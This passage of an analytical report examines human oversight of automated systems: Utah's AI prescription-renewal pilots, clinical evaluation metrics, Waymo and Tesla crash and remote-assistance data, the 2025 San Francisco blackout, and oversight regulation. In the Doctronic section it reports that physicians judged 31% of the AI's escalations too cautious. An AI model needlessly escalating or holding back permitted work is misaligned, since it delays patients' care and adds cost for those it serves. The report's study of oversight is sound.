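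According to the latest detailed accounts, oversight had not been relaxed. In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but Fierce Healthcare found that it was still in the first phase seven months after launch.

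Fierce Healthcare also reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests in the first five months, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations too cautious.

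The 97% agreement rate is biased upwards because only renewals that the first physician questioned got a second opinion. The second physician could therefore raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

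According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate at which reviewers agree with each other is a better benchmark than 100% agreement, but a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medication, has a benchmark close to 100%. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If two physicians reviewing the same renewal agree only about 91% of the time, even an AI as good as a physician would have almost no chance of passing, because about 22 disagreements would be expected in the first 250 requests and only four are allowed.

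Legion could pass if its cases are more clear-cut or if its reviewers tend to accept whatever the AI proposes, and the agreement rate alone wouldn't show which was the reason. Passing would also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because 246 agreements in 250 requests give a lower confidence bound of only about 96%.

An agreement rate also doesn't reflect how dangerous the disagreements are. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes vitamin E and the blood thinner apixaban, and mistakenly renewing apixaban is far more serious. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement. In the first three months, none was worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page for the pilot. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a physician had checked every renewal, so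 this is little evidence of what the AI would do alone. HealthDay reported that the state had removed two drugs from the list by November.

The right baseline for safety is the care that patients would otherwise get. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office compares the pilot with ordinary prescription renewals, which often get only limited individual review. Nobody has yet published error rates for the pilot and ordinary renewals on the same kinds of patient. Such a comparison should include patients who run out of tablets while waiting for a doctor.

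The costs also depend on how often the AI escalates requests to a physician. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, enough for two minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour. If the AI keeps escalating 28% of requests and each escalation takes a physician 7.5 minutes, escalations cost $4.20 averaged over all requests. Sampling 10% of the approved renewals adds about $1.10. Doctronic might recover some of this by charging for the physician separately, since its ordinary video visits cost $39.

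Removing the escalations that physicians considered too cautious would cut the $4.20 to about $2.90. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. But with a less cautious setting, the AI could also approve renewals that it now correctly escalates. The evidence from the first phase would not cover the new setting, so physicians would have to test it before anyone relaxed the review.

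Utah's later pilots vary autonomy with the risk. Nolla's acne app can write new prescriptions, which Doctronic's AI can't, but only for eight medicines. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees Nolla's reviews, which makes the reviewers more independent than Doctronic's. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

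### Which office measures work in medicine

Review rate and cost per case carry over to medicine with small changes. The review rate has to measure the amount of human work as well as the share of cases reviewed. By the office definition, it was 100% in both halves of MASAI, although one half needed 44% fewer readings. For alerts, a hospital should also divide the cost of checking by the number of patients who benefit, as in the sepsis example. READY's held-out test is as useful in a clinic as in an office.

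System reliability works badly when the condition is rare. It was 98.4% in both halves of MASAI, so it would hide the extra cancers found. A programme that told every woman she was healthy would score higher still, at about 99%. Clinics should report sensitivity and specificity separately and, where they need a single figure, weight the errors:

loss per patient = p(1 − s)·L_m + (1 − p)(1 − t)·L_f

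L_m is the loss from a missed case and L_f is the loss from a false alarm. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms (L_m = 100 L_f), the average loss in MASAI was about 11% lower with AI, although the uncertainty about interval cancers also applies to this figure.

The same weights set the threshold for escalation. A patient should go to a human when the chance of disease is above L_f/(L_f + L_m), which here is about 1%. If an AI is 98% sure a woman has no cancer, it should still refer her to a human, because the remaining 2% chance is above the threshold. Most office policies would not require review at that level of confidence.

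Because experts disagree with each other, a clinic needs to compare the AI's rate of agreement with physicians to the physicians' rate of agreement with each other. It can measure both by having two physicians judge the same cases separately, without seeing the AI's answer. The AI passes if its rate is nearly as high as the physicians' rate. Showing that a 91% rate for the AI is no more than three percentage points below the physicians' rate takes roughly 1,100 cases for each rate, far more than the 250 in Utah's first phase. Physicians can share a bad habit, so the clinic also needs to track patient outcomes.

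Measuring patient outcomes can take years. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its main outcome in January 2026. A developer could have replaced the software several times in between. Clinics can use early signs, such as disagreements and side effects, to decide when to stop a system, but they need later outcomes to decide whether it helps. Treatment can also change the outcome that an evaluator planned to check the system against. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient recovers quickly, the alert may look false in the record. Evaluators can avoid this problem by randomly assigning wards or patients to have the system or not, then comparing their outcomes.

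Every site also has to repeat part of the measurement. The sepsis and eye examples show that a rarer condition or worse photographs can almost double the human work even when the model stays the same. A short period of shadow use would reveal such an increase before patients depend on the system, but it would be too short to measure rare harms.

The largest gap is between reading a record and treating a patient. The audit agents that Chatrath and colleagues tested on *CliniCARE-Bench* worked from finished records, and their verdicts did not affect the patient. An agent in live care has to obtain the information first. AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for its scenarios. Human clinicians asked about 40% to 52% and would not be expected to ask about them all, but a reviewer who reads the resulting note can't see the answers to questions that weren't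 asked. A good result on chart audits can therefore help a hospital choose an agent for that task, but before the same agent renews a prescription, the hospital has to test how it questions patients, what its reviewers miss and what happens to the patients afterwards.

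## Driverless vehicles: crash records and remote assistance

A physician can judge each prescription renewal right or wrong, but a driverless taxi steers and brakes continuously, and almost every mile passes without an event worth recording. Companies, regulators and insurers therefore count how often something goes wrong per mile. They have mainly counted disengagements, crashes and insurance claims, all of which can mislead.

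### Disengagements, crashes and claims

A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode, either because the safety driver takes over or because the software hands back control. For years California published each company's annual count, and journalists ranked companies by it. But the count depends heavily on the route and on what the company tells its drivers. A company could lower it by testing on quieter roads, or by telling drivers to intervene later, which would make the tests more dangerous. The count also can't be used to assess taxis with nobody at the wheel, because they have no disengagements.

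Disengagements are also a poor guide to how often a driverless vehicle will need help. Goodall based his estimate of the remote staff needed nationwide on Waymo's 2018 reports, which listed 114 disengagements in about 1.27 million miles, or 0.09 per 1,000 miles. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's California taxis stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), more than 50 times as often, although the software has surely improved. Companies had to report only takeovers prompted by a technical failure or a safety concern, whereas a driverless taxi may request help just to confirm that it can proceed. Under the California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies that test with a driver report miles, collisions and braking events, which sensors can record regardless of the driver's judgment.

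The number of crashes per million miles depends on what counts as a crash. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions in California in the same quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, in data that include any contact, however minor. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.3 per million.

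A change in reporting rules can also be mistaken for a change in safety. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) puts Waymo's rate at about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Part of that fall may come from a 2025 change in federal rules that raised the threshold for reporting. Before then, companies had to report incidents as trivial as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

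Insurance claims avoid some of these problems, because someone must seek compensation and an insurer examines who was responsible. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo researchers found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million Waymo miles than human drivers would have had, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The counts behind those percentages were small. There were two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26, so the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%. Claims can also take years to settle. Because they follow legal responsibility, a taxi that brakes for no good reason and gets hit from behind may produce a claim only against the other driver.

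### Waymo compared with human drivers

IIHS and Waymo have each compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo published its latest figures in September 2026.

| Fewer crashes per mile than human drivers | IIHS, 50 million miles to 2024 | Waymo, 271 million miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would report to police | 68% | – |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% | 82% |
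| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | – | 93% |
| Injury crashes involving cyclists | – | 86% |
| Injury crashes involving motorcyclists | – | 82% |

The two estimates for injury crashes are almost identical, which is reassuring because IIHS classified the crashes itself, although it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because none voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

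The 68% figure depends more on judgement. IIHS started with 736 crashes on public roads in which any company's automation was engaged, and decided that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Its results imply a human rate of about 4 crashes per million miles. If the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes reportable, the reduction would have been 36%. Chance matters less, since with 64 crashes the plausible range for the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. The 68% is also an average across cities with very different results. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

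Waymo's reduction in serious crashes is so large that the small number of crashes barely weakens the evidence for it. At the hub's benchmark of 0.23 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 62 over the same distance, and Waymo's 95% reduction implies it had about three. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably at least 86%. In Los Angeles, the company reports no serious crashes in 67 million miles, where 11 would be expected at the human rate. Average human drivers would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching that record over the same distance.

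Driverless vehicles have still been involved in too few deaths for a reliable comparison with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, and the car did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Two happened before the end of June 2026. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over the miles Waymo had driven by then. This comparison is rough because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

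The benchmark is debatable. Waymo's safety hub uses human crash rates on surface streets, and applying them to freeway miles, where crashes are less frequent, would overstate Waymo's advantage. The average human driver also includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether driverless taxis would reduce injuries, but a passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober professional driver would reduce their risk by less than 82%.

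Critics mostly object to extrapolation. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley, who compiles a public dashboard of these crashes, told the Los Angeles Times that autonomous vehicles are probably safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". That mostly means mild weather and, as Quartz (2026) notes, roads the company has already mapped. Critics also point out that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. These objections don't invalidate the comparison for Phoenix or Los Angeles, but they are good reasons not to apply it to a snowy city or another manufacturer.

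Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its freeways after three of its taxis entered an active construction closure on US 101 and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that California imposed the ban despite the company's crash figures and the lack of injuries on US 101. It also cites a CNN analysis of hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Such a collection can't give a rate without the number of uneventful rides and the same count for human drivers, but it does identify faults that may cause a crash later.

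### Tesla's robotaxis

Much less is known about Tesla. In January 2026, it began carrying passengers in Austin with no human supervisor in the car. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that Tesla had 181 Model Y cars registered as robotaxis in Texas at the end of July and 578 by October, though some may still have carried a human monitor. It also had 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals and so must be driverless. In California, all its robotaxis still had a safety driver.

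According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Tesla confirmed in the summer that it had driven 380,000 driverless miles in its first year, a distance Waymo covers in less than a day. Over that distance, an average human would have about 1.5 police-reportable crashes and less than a one-in-ten chance of a serious one, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence. To show that its serious crash rate was below the human benchmark, Tesla would need about 34 times as many miles without such a crash.

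The blog also complains that Tesla, unlike its competitors, withholds the details of the incidents it reports to the federal safety regulator, so outsiders can't do what IIHS did and remove the trivial ones. A widely shared headline put Tesla's crash rate at nine times the human rate, which even this blog, openly hostile to the company, considers exaggerated. Tesla's crash rate also can't be compared with a human rate that includes the small hours, because its Austin service doesn't run then. In October, Tesla moved the service's closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk explained that the cars still had trouble seeing pets in the dark.

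### The limits of a safety driver

Safety drivers can fail to prevent a crash, even though each one oversees a single vehicle from the driver's seat, with a hand near the wheel. The clearest evidence is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver hit her as she walked a bicycle across a road at night.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel a fraction of a second before the car hit her and braked only afterwards.

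At the car's speed of about 43 mph, a driver who noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact could have stopped in time. Uber's design depended on an attentive driver. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during autonomous driving, and its own software delayed hard braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The previous autumn, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

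The task itself makes inattention likely, so the individual operator is not solely to blame. Goodall's figure of 397 hours between disengagements amounts to about ten weeks of full-time watching for each takeover. IIHS notes that monotonous supervision causes fatigue and that many drivers trust partial automation too much. As with the visual searches described earlier, better software makes the human less likely to catch the remaining errors. Uber could have measured its operators' inattention from its in-car recordings of them, but the NTSB found that the company rarely checked the recordings.

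A good crash record with safety drivers therefore reflects the car and the driver together, and gives no direct evidence of how the car would do alone. An evaluator can try to separate the two by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened at each takeover, but has to make assumptions about how everyone else on the road would have reacted.

### How remote assistance works

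Waymo's driverless taxis replace the person in the car with people at screens, who deal with many vehicles in turn. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A request works like this:

1. The software reaches a situation that it can't resolve or isn't sure about, such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed.
2. The vehicle sends a question to a remote assistant, and may have to wait for the answer.
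3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers, for example by confirming that the way is clear.
4. The software decides whether to use the advice. If it does, it still controls the steering and braking.

Messages between a vehicle and staff in the United States take a median of about 150 milliseconds each way, and about 250 milliseconds if the staff are abroad. This delay is small compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene. At 25 mph, a car travels 9 feet in 250 milliseconds but 180 feet while someone looks at a screen for five seconds. Remote assistance therefore can't prevent an imminent collision. It is useful when the vehicle can stop, or continue safely, while it waits for an answer.

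Companies present the fourth step as protection against bad advice. All seven driverless vehicle companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, said their software would ignore dangerous guidance. But the NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the vehicle incorrect information. The software can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as a pedestrian in the suggested path. It has less basis for rejecting advice it requested because its own confidence was low, so in those cases the system's reliability depends heavily on the human.

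Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the word "advice" understates what remote assistants do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that an assistant is doing part of the driving when they tell a car what colour a traffic light is. Waymo calls the guidance just one more input to the software. Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just an input to a computer. He suggests that a Waymo might properly count as SAE Level 2, which requires constant human supervision, for the tens of seconds in which it asks for help. It would then return to Level 4, which requires no supervision under certain conditions.

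A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society bases the automation level on what the vehicle does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, Level 4 is correct. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be more accurate. This distinction is more practical because an operator can measure how often each happens. But whichever label is used, Koopman's main point still applies. The vehicle and its remote assistants must be safe enough together, and system reliability is meant to measure whether they are.

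Tesla also uses remote driving, and told Senator Markey that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 mph. Delay is more dangerous here because the person is steering from an image that is already out of date. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car moves about 4 feet at 10 mph and 18 feet at 40 mph, so the 10 mph limit is a sensible precaution. Tesla gave the senator no figures for its delays. An evaluator would also have to count remote driving separately, in minutes or miles, because it does not test the software's own driving.

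### How often vehicles ask for help

In February 2026, Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene. None would say. Most gave estimates of communication delays, but Aurora and Tesla did not. May Mobility's messages usually take 100 to 140 milliseconds but can take 500. Motional's take 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the person and 80 in the other direction. Several companies said that a vehicle that loses contact will stop safely on its own.

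The industry had objected to this kind of disclosure two years earlier, when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) proposed that taxi companies report vehicles that get stuck. Waymo and a trade association argued that data on routine stops could mislead the public without improving safety. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the vehicles that someone had to retrieve in person. Waymo also says that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can be certain the vehicle needed the help it received.

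Counts of assistance requests can mislead. A cautious vehicle that requests help too often would look worse than a reckless one that never does, and a company under pressure to report fewer requests might have its vehicles request help less often than they should. But that is a reason to publish more detail alongside the counts, and San Francisco argued that reports of every request would be useful even if many were harmless. The CPUC called the concern about misinterpretation premature and required the reports. It defined a stoppage event as a stop in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Companies report fleet totals for stoppages lasting at least 30 seconds and details of each one lasting at least two minutes.

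California's data now partly answer Markey's question, at least for Waymo. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 206 miles, or 4 for every 100 rides. The figure probably covers only stops of 30 seconds or more, in line with the CPUC's rule, so it would omit requests that were answered quickly or made while the vehicle was moving.

Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's stops per mile stayed flat, but its stops per 100 rides rose by about a fifth with no change in how well the cars drove. The cars drove 18% more miles and gave 3% fewer rides, because 48% of the miles had no passenger. Stops per mile is the better measure for judging the software, and stops per ride is better for working out what a passenger's fare has to cover.

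### What the remote staff cost

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Each person on duty therefore covered about 43 vehicles, half as many as in the invented fleet of the same size. A week has 168 hours, so the company paid for:

70 × 168 = 11,760 staff hours a week

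That is at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, or 2.9 hours per 1,000 miles. Both figures include time spent waiting for requests, so they measure the time Waymo pays for, not how much help the vehicles receive.

The gap between the two may be large. If Waymo's vehicles everywhere stopped for help as often as they did in California, the company would have had about 19,600 such stops a week, with 36 minutes of paid time per stop. A typical stop surely needs much less. The rest of the time presumably goes to shorter requests that California doesn't count, work after collisions, and standing by for busy periods. Nobody outside the company can say in what proportions, so we can't tell from these figures how much a better vehicle would save.

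Waymo does not publish what its remote assistance workers earn. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of customer service representatives, perhaps the closest large occupation, at $20.59 an hour in May 2024. Adding about 40% for benefits gives roughly $29 an hour, or $341,000 a week for the whole team. That is about 85 cents per ride, or 8.5 cents per mile. About half of these workers are abroad, including in the Philippines. If those abroad cost $8 an hour, an invented figure, the total would fall to 54 cents per ride.

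A safety driver would cost far more than remote assistance. At an average speed of 15 mph, also an assumption, each ride takes about 40 minutes of driving, including empty miles, so a driver at $29 an hour would add about $19 to its cost. Remote assistance therefore removes most of the labour cost of supervision, even if the 85-cent estimate is wrong by a factor of two or three.

It does not remove most of the people. The 70 include a US-based team that handles collisions and emergency services, but not the staff who talk to passengers, retrieve stranded cars, and clean and charge the fleet. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker about cleaning and charging the cars. Waymo also has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. Not all of this work is oversight, since any taxi company needs cleaners, but retrieving a car that can't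 continue is.

The fleet has since grown to about 4,000 vehicles, according to Understanding Robots, and DSHR's Blog reported about half a million paid trips a week in August. At the February ratio, 4,000 vehicles would need 93 people on duty. Waymo does not appear to have updated its staffing figure, so it is unclear whether the ratio has improved.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for an answer before going.

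In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that lights began to fail around noon and that its taxis had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some vehicles stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve it.

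The average workload does not explain the backlog. Waymo said its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025). That would average about 19 crossings a minute if all of them took place in the six hours before the suspension. If each crossing had taken one minute of a person's time, about 19 people could have handled the average load, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. The requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer than usual to handle, or both. One substation fire caused all the requests, so Erlang C would have badly underestimated the waits.

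The delays also affected people who were not using robotaxis. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

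The event that left remote assistants unable to answer vehicles also overloaded the company's telephone hotline, the next resort when remote assistance fails. An operator who multiplied separate estimates of the two failure rates would badly underestimate the chance of both failing together.

Waymo's own records were also incomplete. The company knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its vehicles by hand, but the city documented at least four and believes there were more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not say how many vehicles had stalled. Waymo released the total three weeks later. San Francisco still has no access to the location and duration of each stop, which it wants for emergency planning.

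Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that the blackout did not affect its cars, which completed every ride. But those cars had human drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the advantage of one supervisor per vehicle. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who co-wrote the drone study on waiting times, thinks people are there for the moments when the system does not respond as it should. She told Reuters that companies should have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, and Koopman wanted proof that they could handle an earthquake.

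Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so vehicles there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also changes the oversight policy, because more vehicles will now cross dark junctions without a human's confirmation. The company has to test those crossings separately.

### From reviewed cases to requests for help

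An operator can still use READY's held-out test to set a vehicle's threshold for asking for help, but must redefine almost every quantity.

| In the clinical audit | In a driverless fleet |
|---|---|
| Share of cases that end correctly | Harmful events per million miles, by severity |
| Share of cases sent to a human | Requests and staff hours per 1,000 miles |
| Chance that the reviewer settles the case correctly | Chance that a correct answer arrives in time |
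| Cost per case | Cost per mile or per ride, including standby |
| Errors the agent states with confidence | Dangerous situations in which the vehicle never asks |

Response time has the biggest effect on the reviewer success rate, because a taxi that waits ten minutes for a correct answer may delay an ambulance by ten minutes. An operator should therefore set a time limit and count late answers as failures. It should also report the slowest 1% of answers and the worst hour of the year, because a blackout barely changes an annual average.

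The harm rate of the combined system is then:

H = u + r·e

Here u is the rate of harmful events in which the vehicle never asked for help, r is the rate of requests, and e is the share of requests that end in harm because the answer was wrong, late or missing. Suppose a company wants failed assistance to cause at most 0.023 serious crashes per million miles, a tenth of the rate for human drivers. If r is California's 4,900 stops per million miles, no more than one request in about 213,000 could lead to a serious crash. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 640,000 requests without a serious crash, roughly a year of Waymo's recorded stops in California.

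No human reviewer is right 99.9995% of the time, so the vehicle has to prevent most wrong answers from causing harm by stopping before it requests help and continuing to avoid obstacles after it receives an answer. This is an advantage over the audit, which had no way to catch a reviewer's mistake before the final verdict. Evaluators can test these protections by deliberately sending wrong answers to vehicles in simulation or on a closed track and counting how many lead to dangerous driving.

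The other term, u, is harder to measure, and the office method transfers worst here. Researchers in the audit had an answer key for every case, including those the agent was confident about, but a fleet has none for miles driven without a help request or an incident. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes vehicles that drove into construction zones and flooded streets and past stopped school buses. A human driver would usually have recognised the danger at once. Extra remote staff would not have helped in any incident where the vehicle failed to request assistance. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over construction zones, yet the November incidents happened after its corrections.

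An operator can estimate u by having people review recorded miles for moments when the vehicle should have requested help. The reviewers would check a random sample of miles and a larger sample from places known to be difficult. They will miss some of these moments, so the operator also has to measure the share they find.

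## How regulation sets the amount of oversight

The law may prevent an operator from choosing the cheapest safe oversight policy, even after the operator has measured its agent, its reviewers and its costs. It can fix whether a human decides, who that human may be, how many machines one person supervises, how quickly they respond, where they work and what the operator records. Each kind of rule affects a different part of the budget. Requiring a human to decide raises the review rate, while requiring certain qualifications raises the hourly cost of reviewers.

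### Whether a human must decide

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if they can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a 2016 law excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must advise a health professional. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the fourth condition, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. The AI in the MASAI mammography trial fails the first condition, however carefully radiologists check its work. An agent that decides without a clinician fails the last two.

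The January 2026 guidance keeps this framework, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, but applies it more flexibly. According to Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce device rules against some software that gives only a single recommendation. National Law Review reports that the agency also removed most of the language that automatically disqualified software for time-critical decisions. It will instead consider time pressure and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can really review the advice, so a sepsis alert could still be disqualified.

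The exclusion can move costs from the developer to the hospital. Suppose device authorisation would cost a developer $2 million, or $2 a case over a million cases. The developer avoids that cost by showing clinicians the evidence behind each recommendation, which takes them two minutes to read. If clinicians' time costs $120 an hour, hospitals pay $4 a case. The exclusion depends on what the software is designed to let clinicians do, so the developer doesn't have to measure how many errors they catch.

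Some states require a clinician's decision regardless of how the FDA classifies the software. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, a health insurer can let software approve a request alone, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. If 15% of requests would otherwise be refused and each review costs $15, the law adds an average of $2.25 per request. Illinois went further for psychotherapy in 2025 by requiring a licensed professional to review and approve every treatment plan that AI generates. The review rate for those plans is therefore 100%, however accurate the agent is.

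Payment rules can instead discourage oversight. American insurers use billing code 92228 for retinal images that a clinician interprets remotely and 92229 for images that software interprets alone at the point of care. The payment under 92229 includes nothing for a physician's work. If it were $45 and the software and staff cost $35, adding a $15 physician check would turn a clinic's $10 surplus into a $5 loss. The clinic is allowed to add the check but would have to fund it from other revenue.

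Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but the Act doesn't set a review rate for hospitals. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a hospital could comply through approval, review or standby.

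These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Software that triages emergency patients can fall into the first group, while most diagnostic software belongs to the second.

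Diagnostic software therefore has to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. The Act lets a developer combine the two assessments, but device law applies mainly to manufacturers, so the Act's duties for hospitals are largely additional. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the amendments clarify how the Act interacts with sector rules. The Act leaves requirements for cars and aircraft to vehicle and aviation law, whose drafters must take Article 14 into account, so that article doesn't directly set a driverless taxi company's staffing duties.

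California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a company to test an ordinary vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver in the vehicle before it can apply to test without one. At 15 mph and $29 an hour, those miles cost about $97,000 in wages. They provide little evidence about serious crashes. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash excludes only rates above 60 per million miles, about 260 times the human benchmark of 0.23. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, which would still exclude only rates above about 26 times that benchmark. Most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, which the state also requires.

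### When the evidence is missing

European aviation law requires two pilots on large airliners until someone proves that the second is unnecessary. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other slept, which could reduce the number of relief pilots on long flights. They also proposed possibly moving to a single pilot for the whole flight later. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency examined whether the cruise proposal could be as safe as current operations, and it examined single-pilot flights in a companion report.

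In 2025, EASA concluded that equal safety between single-pilot and two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. A second pilot can notice the first pilot's mistakes and take over if the first becomes ill or falls asleep, so a replacement system would have to do both. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

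This finding does not show that flying with one pilot awake is more dangerous. Two pilots remain in place because those who want to remove one must show that it is not. Airlines can afford a second pilot more easily than taxi companies can afford a safety driver, because they can spread the cost over more passengers. If a pilot costs $200 an hour and the aircraft carries 250 passengers, the extra cost is 80 cents per passenger per hour. A safety driver at $29 an hour may be protecting a single passenger, though other road users benefit too.

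### Who may do the job

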